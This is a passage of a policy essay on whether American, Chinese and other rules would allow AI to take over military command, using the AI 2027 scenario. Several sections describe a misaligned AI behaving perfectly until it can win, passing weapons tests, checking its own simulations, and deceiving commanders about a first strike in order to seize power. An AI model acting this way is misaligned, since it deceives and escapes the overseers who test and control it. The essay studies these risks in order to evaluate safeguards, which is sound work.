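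None of these requires a fully automated army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could stop everyone else from intervening.

A misaligned AI could benefit from any of these plots. Forethought expects that if the plotters didn't know their AI was misaligned, their coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from them. The plotters would have helped the AI considerably by removing the legislators, judges and officers who might have objected to its growing role.

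### Safeguards against the leader and against the AI

Forethought wants governments to divide control of military AI so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. Separate officers could each command a small group of machines, or large operations could require several people's approval. This would restrain an ambitious president but would do much less to restrain a misaligned AI that was willing to act without approval.

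Another proposal is to train military AI to obey the law and refuse orders that would help a coup. For this to work, the AI would sometimes have to refuse a commander who insisted that his orders were legal. Many rulers would dislike that. People worried about misalignment might dislike it too, because an AI that is allowed to disobey can use that permission as an excuse when it disobeys for its own reasons.

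Other safeguards would help against both dangers. Forethought recommends buying from several suppliers that use models from different AI developers, since five drone companies that all relied on one model could share its hidden loyalties. Independent auditors would examine the models, their training data and their training code, starting inside the AI companies long before the army bought anything. Autonomous weapons would also have a remote off-switch that didn't depend on the AI's own judgement. The switch would need very good protection, though, because an enemy who learned to use it could disarm the country.

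A leader who wanted a coup would try to remove these safeguards. Forethought accepts this but argues that he couldn't remove all of them alone, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if an easy opportunity came up.

### Whether fear slows the handover

The ruler in McMahon and Slantchev's model wants an army of size 3 but builds one of only 2.2 for fear that it will rebel. If she believed that an AI army couldn't rebel, she would build one of size 3. The less she trusted her officers, the more she would gain by replacing them. So the guardianship dilemma probably gives a ruler who already fears his generals a reason to hand command to AI sooner.

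A ruler would still have to survive the transition to an AI army. Officers who expected to be replaced might overthrow him before the AI was deployed, as the mamluks did to Turanshah when he began promoting other men. The ruler would also have to trust whoever trained the AI. Putting all AI development under one government project would make it easier to supervise, but Forethought warns that it would also leave the army dependent on a single source.

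A ruler would probably begin by giving an AI command of a small guard near the capital, which is how rulers began their second armies. That guard could be enough for a misaligned AI to remove him. But the AI wouldn't be commanding a campaign or running factories, so it would still need a great many people to cooperate.

In an established democracy, the officers are already loyal to the constitution, so a leader who doesn't intend to break it has less to gain from handing command to AI. Legislators, judges and officers can also obstruct the handover, so fear of a disloyal force is more likely to slow it there, at least in peacetime.

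In both kinds of state, rulers' fear that an AI force could turn on them protects people only from an AI that looks disloyal. In the slowdown ending, for example, the Chinese government's suspicion of DeepCent-2 fades once the AI has built up a good record.

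## What American rules let AI decide

A president who wanted to give an AI command of an army would still need officers and officials to carry out the order, and they follow written rules. The fourth premise is that those rules, and the habits around them, would allow the handover. The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. It is a policy rather than a law, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

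### What the directive requires of a weapon

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or specify when someone must exercise that judgment. A commander who decides in the morning to send a weapon into a particular valley for two hours, knowing what it would attack there, could arguably meet the standard even if nobody is watching when it fires.

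So the directive doesn't require a human in the loop, although the Pentagon has described it as if it did. In June 2026 an official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is hard to reconcile with the text, which sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further input from an operator.

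The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons either. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). According to Lawfare, many people wrongly believe that it does ban them, including some inside the Pentagon. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the updated directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

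The scrutiny a weapon gets depends largely on how precisely a person chooses its targets. A weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects individual targets or a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. A group made up of every tank of a certain model is too broad to count. The same missile is therefore semi-autonomous when sent after six tanks that an operator has picked out, but autonomous when sent to find and hit any tank of that model.

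Most autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval, each from three senior officials. Before formal development, the three are the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment, that lawyers have done a preliminary review, and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must stop or get more input from an operator.

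A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research. This time the officials need evidence from tests. They also check that trained operators can switch off the weapon's functions, that someone will monitor it, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. If developers later make a substantial change to its algorithms, mission, targets or surroundings, the new version may have to go through both reviews again.

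Four groups of weapons can skip these senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select objects rather than people as targets;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by attacking objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, which might include some jammers.

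Phalanx fits the second group when it defends a crewed ship under supervision. The exemptions cover only the senior reviews, and the ordinary rules on buying and testing weapons still apply.

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define an urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver could let the military field an autonomous weapon sooner, but on paper the weapon must still be designed to allow human judgment, tested and reviewed for legality.

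### What the tests would catch

Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for "unanticipated emergent behavior". After the weapon enters service, they must test software changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. These requirements are more demanding than anything OpenBrain offers the President in *AI 2027*.

The tests are designed to catch failures, which the directive defines as a weapon not performing as intended. A misaligned AI that behaved perfectly until it could win would pass. The requirement for quick reprogramming has the same limit, because engineers can only correct behaviour that somebody has noticed. The directive also calls for automated tools, such as simulations, to check software changes wherever feasible. If an AI like Agent-5 ran those simulations, it would be checking its own work.

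One requirement comes closer to the problem than the others. Relevant personnel must have an "appropriate understanding" of the AI and how it was developed. A strict reviewer could use this to refuse any system whose goals nobody could inspect, which might keep Agent-5 out of weapons altogether, but a lenient reviewer could accept a good test record as enough understanding.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the reviewers are. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about specific weapons, a Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the process for any particular system.

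### Campaigns, factories and cyberattacks

The directive doesn't apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, mines or any autonomous system that isn't a weapon, so it doesn't cover most of what the takeover scenarios depend on. A drone that picks its own targets could need two rounds of approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials, but the directive doesn't require those approvals for a program that drafts the plan for 10,000 drones or the schedule of the factory that builds them.

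If planning software chose a target and a drone attacked it without an operator having selected it, the two together would meet the definition of an autonomous weapon on any sensible reading. But software can decide which front gets the drones, when the attack starts and what the attack is meant to achieve without selecting any targets.

The directive allows engagement authority to be delegated down to the bottom row of the scale of delegation, where the AI acts and nobody can stop it in time. A drone beyond radio contact could be allowed to operate this way if it stayed within its commander's limits of time and place. The Pentagon's ethical principles require an ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but a timer that shuts the drone down might satisfy that. The directive sets no limit on how far command and production can be delegated.

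### From January to June 2026

The 2026 changes began in January, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum to speed up the adoption of AI. Its aim, as quoted by NOTUS, is "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". An officer who turned down an AI tool would now have to explain why, though the aim itself gives no AI system the authority to act.

In April the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what American forces attack. It didn't announce the change, which the public learned of in late June from a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The document isn't classified, but the latest edition available to the public dates from 2018.

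The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions. It anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move targeting from the second row of the scale to the third. It also suggests that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". This official military document therefore shares the race premise of the takeover accounts, although it uses "may" where they use "will".

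The rest of the doctrine is more cautious. It warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't provide them. An appendix makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use. This comes closer to a rule about operational command than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it still allows software to choose the priorities as long as the commander is responsible for them.

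On 5 June President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI for the military and the intelligence agencies. He gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told the Pentagon to review it every year after that. He also ordered agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. The memorandum replaced National Security Memorandum 25.

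Some of the definitions in NSPM-11 matter more for a handover than its general enthusiasm for AI. AI systems must be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A person on the loop can meet this standard without approving actions in advance. Systems must also be steerable, meaning that people can shape their internal behaviour towards given objectives. This is close to a requirement that military AI be aligned. Nobody knows how to verify that an AI like Agent-5 meets it, and the memorandum leaves the test methods to the National Security Agency and others, who had 120 days to submit them.

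The memorandum also defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals" who exercise authority. That word presumably means people, so nobody could formally put an AI in the chain while the definition stands. But the rule wouldn't apply to an AI that drafted every order for a general to sign, because that AI would be outside the chain.

Another provision would get in the way of *AI 2027*'s plot more directly. Agencies must bring in models from several suppliers, and the memorandum complains about "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". The drafters seem to have had prices and supply in mind rather than takeover, but a military that ran on several companies' models would be closer to Lukas Finnveden's proposal than one that ran only on Agent-5. (The same memorandum forbids leaving suppliers able to disable military AI, which makes it harder for a company to intervene if its model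 misbehaves.)

Trump also ordered a classified annex within 90 days. Some rules on military AI may therefore be secret, and they could be stricter or looser than the public ones.

### Gallego's objections and the agent network

A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that 90 days was a short time to work out how changes to the directive might endanger American troops (Gallego, 2026). He wrote that weaker reviews could lead to more attacks on friendly forces and civilians, and that an allied country that suffered one might close its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who understood this could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

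He sent six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. One was about preventing friendly fire, including cases that start with a recommendation from decision-support software, which the directive doesn't cover. Another was whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He hadn't heard back when NOTUS spoke to him the following week.

Gallego asks about weapons that go wrong or that an enemy fools. He doesn't ask how the Pentagon would recognise a system that worked very well and had goals of its own. The safeguards he defends would still slow a handover, because they make people examine a system before they use it. Horowitz is less worried about the revision. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first.

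On 25 June, the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents (software that carries out multi-step tasks) for battle management, decision support and targeting. According to an earlier version of the Bloomberg story, published in Spanish in Formosa Deportiva as *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, the agents would continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options. The aim is to turn intelligence into options faster.

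Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That puts it in the second row of the scale, where the AI proposes and people usually approve. But Stanley's promise is only about targeting, and battle management includes other decisions. How much commanders really decide will depend on how they use the network.

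In a statement carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official also told Bloomberg that "Department AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions". This is consistent with Phalanx, which finds and shoots at missiles by itself, if the official was using "AI" to mean newer software that learns from data, and not the older automation in a ship's gun. On that reading, the statement is a claim about how the Pentagon uses AI at present. Directive 3000.09 would not prevent the Pentagon from later using AI to select and strike targets, provided that the right officials approved the weapon.

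### The missing revision

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. News searches up to early December found no report of a revised directive, so the 2023 version is the latest publicly known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may have issued a new version quietly, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told its clients that the revision could radically change the American approach to AI in war. But the instruction in NSPM-11 calls only for the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command, and the Pentagon could satisfy it with a few changes to definitions. The yearly review may matter more than the first update. Each review gives officials a chance to loosen the rules a little to match what AI can do by then, and no single change need look like a decision to hand control to AI. Officials could also use the reviews to tighten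 the rules.

The Pentagon has meanwhile sped up its reviews without rewriting the directive. On 28 September Hegseth signed a memo on weapons that shoot down or disable drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should now finish reviewing such a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. One service may not repeat another's safety review unless something important has changed, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. These instructions are sensible for soldiers under attack from drones, and the memo doesn't change the rules on using the weapons. But lawyers with only 10 days will examine a weapon less closely than they would with more time, even if the form they sign is the same.

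Two days later Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) explains that a new command of this kind needs authority from Congress. The memo Vincent obtained, dated 30 November, sets a deadline of 7 January 2027 for sending Trump a nominee to lead it. If Congress doesn't pass the legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo. The planners evidently expect to get at least part of what they want either way.

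Owen West and Max Strasiser, who run the project to create the command, have also explained how it would choose what to buy. In a letter described in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, they wrote that the Pentagon will expand or drop systems based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. For drones, this is probably better than buying whatever looks best on paper. If the Pentagon chose an AI commander the same way, it would pick the one that won the most exercises, and Agent-5 would do very well in them.

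### What Congress might add

Congress could bind the Pentagon more firmly, because a deputy secretary can't waive a law unless the law allows it. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. It would also forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. The Pentagon would have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

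The provision on planning would extend the directive's standard from weapons to part of operational command. The standard would still be vague, because the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would involve. A general who read an AI's plan for ten minutes and approved it could claim to have exercised an appropriate level of judgment.

The nuclear provision is clearer, but an AI could influence a nuclear decision without making it. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is preparing a first strike. If a president had to decide whether to launch based on such a warning, he would make the decision himself, as the bill requires, but for reasons the AI had supplied.

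None of this is in force. The House passed its bill in July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a mid-November briefing. The Senate's bill got through committee but failed a procedural vote, and the full Senate hadn't returned to it by then, though congressional staff were negotiating a compromise. If the two houses don't pass one before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, both bills expire. Democrats, who won both houses in November, would then write the next version, and the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee has promised closer oversight of the Pentagon. The Senate bill would also authorise a command for robotic and autonomous systems much like Hegseth's, so the same law could both limit what AI may decide and create the organisation most eager to use it.

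### *AI 2027* under today's rules

The table compares the main American decisions in *AI 2027* with the directive, NSPM-11, the doctrine and the Pentagon's guidance on software. Other laws might affect some of these decisions. The degrees of delegation are approximate because the story doesn't always give enough detail to place a decision exactly.

| Decision in the story | Degree of delegation | Position under these rules |
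|---|---|---|
| Officials put AI into command-and-control networks (August 2027) | The AI advises or proposes | Allowed, and already under way with the agent network |
| OpenBrain lets Agent-5 help with defence research (November 2027) | The AI proposes or acts while people watch | Allowed, but people must approve AI changes to safety-critical code |
| OpenBrain lets Agent-5 carry out cyberattacks on China (November 2027) | The AI acts | Outside the directive; other laws would decide |
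| Officials and military leaders consult Agent-5 directly (December 2027) | The AI advises | Allowed, and in line with NSPM-11 |
| Commanders field new weapons that choose their own targets (mid-2028) | The AI acts | Allowed after two senior reviews, or sooner with a waiver |
| Agent-5 plans campaigns and generals approve the plans (implied, 2028) | The AI proposes | Allowed; the Senate bill would require human judgment |
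| Agent-5 gives orders to forces itself (implied, 2028) | The AI acts | Conflicts with NSPM-11's definition of the chain of command |
| Agent-5 runs arms factories (2028) | The AI acts while people watch | None of these rules covers it |
| Consensus-1 replaces both countries' AIs (2029) | The AI acts and nobody can stop it | Possibly contrary to NSPM-11, if China could disable or alter it |

Probably only the new weapons would need a waiver. Agent-5 promises them within a few months, and each would need two rounds of approval, plus more whenever Agent-5 substantially changed the algorithms. Commanders who believed that a Chinese first strike was coming could easily claim an urgent military need. Even with waivers, people would have to test the weapons and review their legality, and Agent-5 would presumably offer to help with both.

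The guidance on software requires AI-written code to go through the same or similar checks as code written by people, and developers remain accountable for it, MeriTalk reports. An AI that rewrote a weapon's software every night would produce far more safety-critical changes than people could read. The Pentagon would have to slow the AI down, relax the rule or let reviewers approve changes they hadn't understood. In that last case, the AI would in practice decide what changed, even though the rule was still in force.

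Consensus-1 is a harder case. NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no adversary can disable an AI system that American troops depend on, or alter it without the government's approval. Consensus-1 would have trouble meeting this requirement because it is designed partly by China's AI and runs on hardware that both countries inspect. But by then the President would have signed a treaty with China, and he could have withdrawn the memorandum the same day.

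Except for any that Congress makes, these rules restrain a reckless colonel far more than they restrain his superiors. The deputy secretary of defense approved the current directive, and the same office grants the waivers. A president can order a new version in 90 days, as Trump did. In *AI 2027*, the President and the top commanders want the handover, so they could change any of these rules that blocked it.

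They would still have to involve other people. Representatives of ten Pentagon offices, including lawyers and testers, support the senior reviews, and the directive requires all of them to be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces. Any of them could object, resign or talk to a journalist. In the story, a leaked memo leads to the Oversight Committee. A waiver would bypass most of these people, and a plan to give Agent-5 only campaign planning and the factories would not require these reviews at all.

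## What China and other states allow

American rules would allow much of the handover in *AI 2027*, but the scenario also depends on China's leaders putting DeepCent-2 in charge of their forces. If they refused, American commanders would have less reason to hurry, and DeepCent-2, Agent-5's partner, would not control an army. China has published nothing as detailed as Directive 3000.09, so most of what outsiders know about its plans comes from military journals, purchase requests and state media.

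### What Chinese officers write about command

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), explains the three stages in which China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), plan to modernise. Mechanisation gives the PLA enough modern weapons. Informatisation connects those weapons and collects the data they produce. "Intelligentization" then uses AI to manage the data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. Xi Jinping set out this sequence in 2020, aiming for a world-class army by mid-century.

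Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025, mostly in journals with PLA ties. Many deal with the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. Two writers from an air defence brigade describe an "order dispatch" model similar to a ride-hailing app. The software takes a live list of targets, works out what each available weapon could do, assigns the strikes and completes the kill chain on its own. Even if people wrote the list, the software would decide which forces did what, which is part of operational command.

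Some PLA writers expect AI to take command and make decisions jointly with human officers, each making up for the other's weaknesses, according to *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (Iida, 2022), a study from a Japanese defence institute. No public American rule goes this far, though the PLA writers are predicting what will happen rather than setting rules.

The PLA has reason to delegate both for speed and because it doubts its own officers. It uses the phrase "five incapables" for commanders who struggle to judge a situation, understand what their superiors want, make operational decisions, deploy forces or deal with surprises. In *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) find that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to compensate for these weaknesses.

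This is a more direct path to handing command to AI than speed is. If an officer's superiors think he can't judge a situation, he would need some courage to overrule software that supposedly can. But Bresnick warns in *China Bets Big on Military AI* that the PLA's centralised decision-making may limit what it gains from such tools. Software that gives a colonel a better plan in ten minutes doesn't help much if he has to wait a day for permission to use it.

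### AI commanders in the laboratory

Chinese researchers have been testing AI commanders in war games for almost a decade. In September 2017 a program called Prophet 1.0, playing without human help, beat human teams seven games to one, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting*. That December it beat top teams three to one. A later system, War Skull, can adapt to different opponents, but Defense One reports that its value in real combat is uncertain, partly because it can be unpredictable in complex scenarios.

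The most ambitious experiment gave an AI supreme command in large simulated campaigns involving every branch of the PLA. Chen's *South China Morning Post* article, *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*, reports that a team at a National Defence University college in Shijiazhuang modelled the AI on human commanders, including their personalities and flaws. It has no authority outside the laboratory. Because it copies human flaws, it seems better suited to playing a general in war games than to commanding forces in a real war, so it isn't much like Agent-5.

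Aiwu LLM+ may be closer to practical use. Defense One reports that a laboratory at the People's Armed Police Engineering University built it to use large language models to plan tasks inside command information systems. In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm software on real drones, and that one operator could control more than 200 of them as they flew in formation and divided up tasks. No operator could supervise 200 drones individually, so the software must be making many small decisions, though these are still far from setting the goals of a campaign.

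### What the PLA is trying to buy

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 unclassified AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. In one, the PLA asked for software to help operational commanders plan responses to "major international and domestic events". In others, it asked for tools to allocate resources, set military objectives and predict political unrest from news and social media. One system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

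In requests like the first two, the PLA is seeking help with operational command, which is more relevant to the takeover accounts than another self-guided missile would be. But most of the requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system, so the PLA seems to be trying out many ideas cheaply. All the examples involving plans and objectives are for decision support.

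Contracts are stronger evidence than requests because someone has agreed to do the work. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counts 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from the same two years, made to 1,560 organisations. State-owned firms and research institutions with long ties to the PLA still lead. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that the PLA is also adopting commercial language models and has asked for help deploying models from some of China's top AI developers. A model like DeepCent's could therefore already reach the PLA through existing channels.

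Evidence of what the PLA has achieved is much harder to find. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions that units were using AI to manage supplies. They found only conceptual discussion in PLA publications of using AI to speed up decisions or make many machines fight together, with no concrete applications or published results.

### "The Party commands the gun"

Chen reports that China forbids AI to lead its armed forces. The ban rests on a principle much older than AI, "The Party commands the gun", under which only the Communist Party's Central Military Commission can mobilise the PLA. Drones and robot dogs at the front are gaining freedom to move and fire, while people at headquarters keep command authority. The principle is therefore a clearer barrier to a formal handover of operational command than anything in Directive 3000.09, but it does little to limit AI's authority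 to engage targets.

The rule is also meant to ensure loyalty by stopping generals from acting without the Party. An AI that advised the Commission and left it to issue the orders would not break the rule, even if the Commission rarely disagreed with the AI. Xi, who chairs the Commission, may also not trust his generals. In October 2025 the Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the Commission. A leader who fears his officers might find an obedient AI attractive.

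Wang and colleagues found no article in the PLA's writing specifically about making AI politically reliable, which is surprising because the PLA posts political officers to watch its commanders. They suggest that the PLA may assume that any system it uses already meets the Party's requirements. If so, Chinese leaders could be less prepared for disloyalty in an AI system than in a military officer.

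PLA writers worry about AI that makes mistakes. They complain that they lack real combat data to train it on. They also warn about hallucinations (confident false statements) and "information cocoons", in which officers see only what the software shows them, and they expect enemies to feed the AI fake signals and maps. An earlier study, CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, covers 59 Chinese articles from 2020 to 2022 and finds that many experts think the PLA is behind the American military in developing and fielding AI. Its companion summary, *Key Takeaways China's Military AI Roadblocks*, adds that these experts seem worried about weak testing standards.

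Worries about losing control are rarer. Rong and Hu (2025), in *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, ask in the PLA's official newspaper whether humans could control a machine more intelligent than they are. Hu designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. They also describe a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with people. A country's weapons deter enemies much less if AGI isn't allowed to fire them, but allowing it means that machines with no stake in human life decide who dies. Rong and Hu conclude that AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" to human values, but they don't explain how an army would check that it is.

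Their article seems to have had no follow-up. Wang and colleagues found little in the PLA's recent writing about uncontrolled AI or escalation, and say they can't tell whether its researchers lack interest, leave the subject to civilians or discuss it in secret. Earlier writing expressed more concern. CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?* reports that, in a review of more than 50 Chinese articles, many defence experts feared rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. In 2023 the army's newspaper still listed loss of human control among the risks. PLA researchers may have moved on to practical questions as the technology became available to them.

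### A ban that would stop very little

In April 2018 China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it supported banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development, and its definition, given in a position paper that month, was very narrow. It listed five characteristics:

- the weapon is lethal;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task;
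- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover only weapons that hardly any army would want, since they would be as likely to attack their own side as the enemy. A drone that picked its own targets would be legal if it left civilians alone or had a working off-switch. The definition is narrower than even the bottom row of the scale of delegation. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" weapons with these features while allowing others with a high degree of autonomy, provided they stayed under human control.

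The fifth characteristic describes something like a misaligned AI, which develops in ways its makers didn't expect. But because the definition covers only weapons, a system like DeepCent-2 could plan a war and run the drone factories without falling under the ban.

### Russia, Ukraine and Britain

Russia has told the UN talks that existing law is enough and that each state should decide what human control requires. That position leaves its army free to delegate to AI as it likes. Russia reportedly uses Lancet drones with advanced autonomous targeting, but it is unclear how much people take part in the final decision, according to *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article on the Greek news site in.gr.

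More is known about how Ukraine uses AI in battle than about its rules for doing so. The same article reports that Ukraine's Saker Scout drone uses computer vision to recognise and attack types of military target that people chose in advance. The drone would probably count as an autonomous weapon under the American directive when used this way. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators.

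Even so, people still fly most drones in the war by hand, and the drones don't coordinate with one another, according to Wang and colleagues. The two armies have more reason to delegate than any others. They have visibly given software the authority to engage targets only in some drones and for part of the flight, and there is no public sign that either lets software run a campaign.

At the end of May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain might let AI choose targets. According to Semafor's summary, officials were considering whether to lift requirements that humans always make that choice. But the published policy, from 2022, is looser than the requirements Semafor describes. According to in.gr, it requires human involvement appropriate to the circumstances whenever a system identifies, selects and attacks targets.

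Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* that it must be possible to remove the human when necessary, because Britain's adversaries won't accept the same limits. He said this was consistent with government policy, and the policy's wording arguably supports him, since the appropriate human involvement could sometimes be very small. He also said some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention. The newspaper reported that officials wanted more flexibility, but it did not report any decision to change the rules.

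Britain has since changed government, and Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that the new one has strengthened the country's commitment to AI. In November the campaign group Action on Armed Violence objected to Britain's plans for autonomous targeting. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, warns of the danger to civilians and criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to tell whether its software was choosing targets badly.

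### What states have promised each other

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the most specific joint commitment America and China have made about AI and command. It shows that Beijing will publicly accept a limit on formally handing command to AI, at least for its most dangerous weapons. But it was a political statement without inspections or penalties, and it doesn't cover conventional forces or the warnings and advice a leader would use to make a nuclear decision.

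The UN talks include more countries but have produced less. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. At the convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed negotiating a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while America, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. According to a Ukrainian report, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), Russia drew out the talks to obstruct tougher limits. Ukraine was among the states that backed or would accept a binding protocol, although it was fielding drones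 that such a protocol might restrict.

The governments agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that a group of experts will also make recommendations on whether it should be. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, and wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people.

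A strong treaty of that kind would make it harder to give AI the authority to engage targets. It probably wouldn't prevent the handover in *AI 2027*, because the talks, like the American directive, don't cover software that plans campaigns or manages factories.

America and China have also begun to talk directly about AI. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue covers the technology's risks and benefits. A separate channel is meant to help defuse serious incidents. InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not specify which incidents would count or what information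 each side would share.

In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US-China dialogue on AI had begun. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". That phrase could cover military command, but neither government has announced any limit on military AI as part of the dialogue.

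Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA expect a modest channel. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A working channel might prevent the kind of accidental war that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, but it would do little about Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, which try hard not to cause any incident until they have won.

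### How good the grounds for fear are

Each side can quote statements by the other that sound alarming, such as the PLA's "order dispatch" article and the American targeting doctrine on completely autonomous systems. Each side also uses the other to justify its own plans. CSET finds that Chinese experts often cite the gap with America as a reason to speed up research, and a similar argument about America's adversaries appears in Carns and in the American doctrine. Rong and Hu want China to learn how to guard against an enemy's surprise attack using AGI.

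For autonomous weapons, the fear has a basis in what armies already do. Russia and Ukraine are using drones with some ability to choose targets, and each can take apart the other's wreckage to learn how the drones work. An army that expects to face such drones has good reason to want its own.

The evidence that a rival is handing over operational command to AI is much weaker, and for China it consists almost entirely of Chinese documents and state media. These could mislead in either direction, since researchers may exaggerate a foreign threat to get funding and state media may exaggerate success, while the most advanced work would probably be secret. The purchase requests are hard for outsiders to check because Probasco and colleagues don't cite individual documents and say the originals are no longer online.

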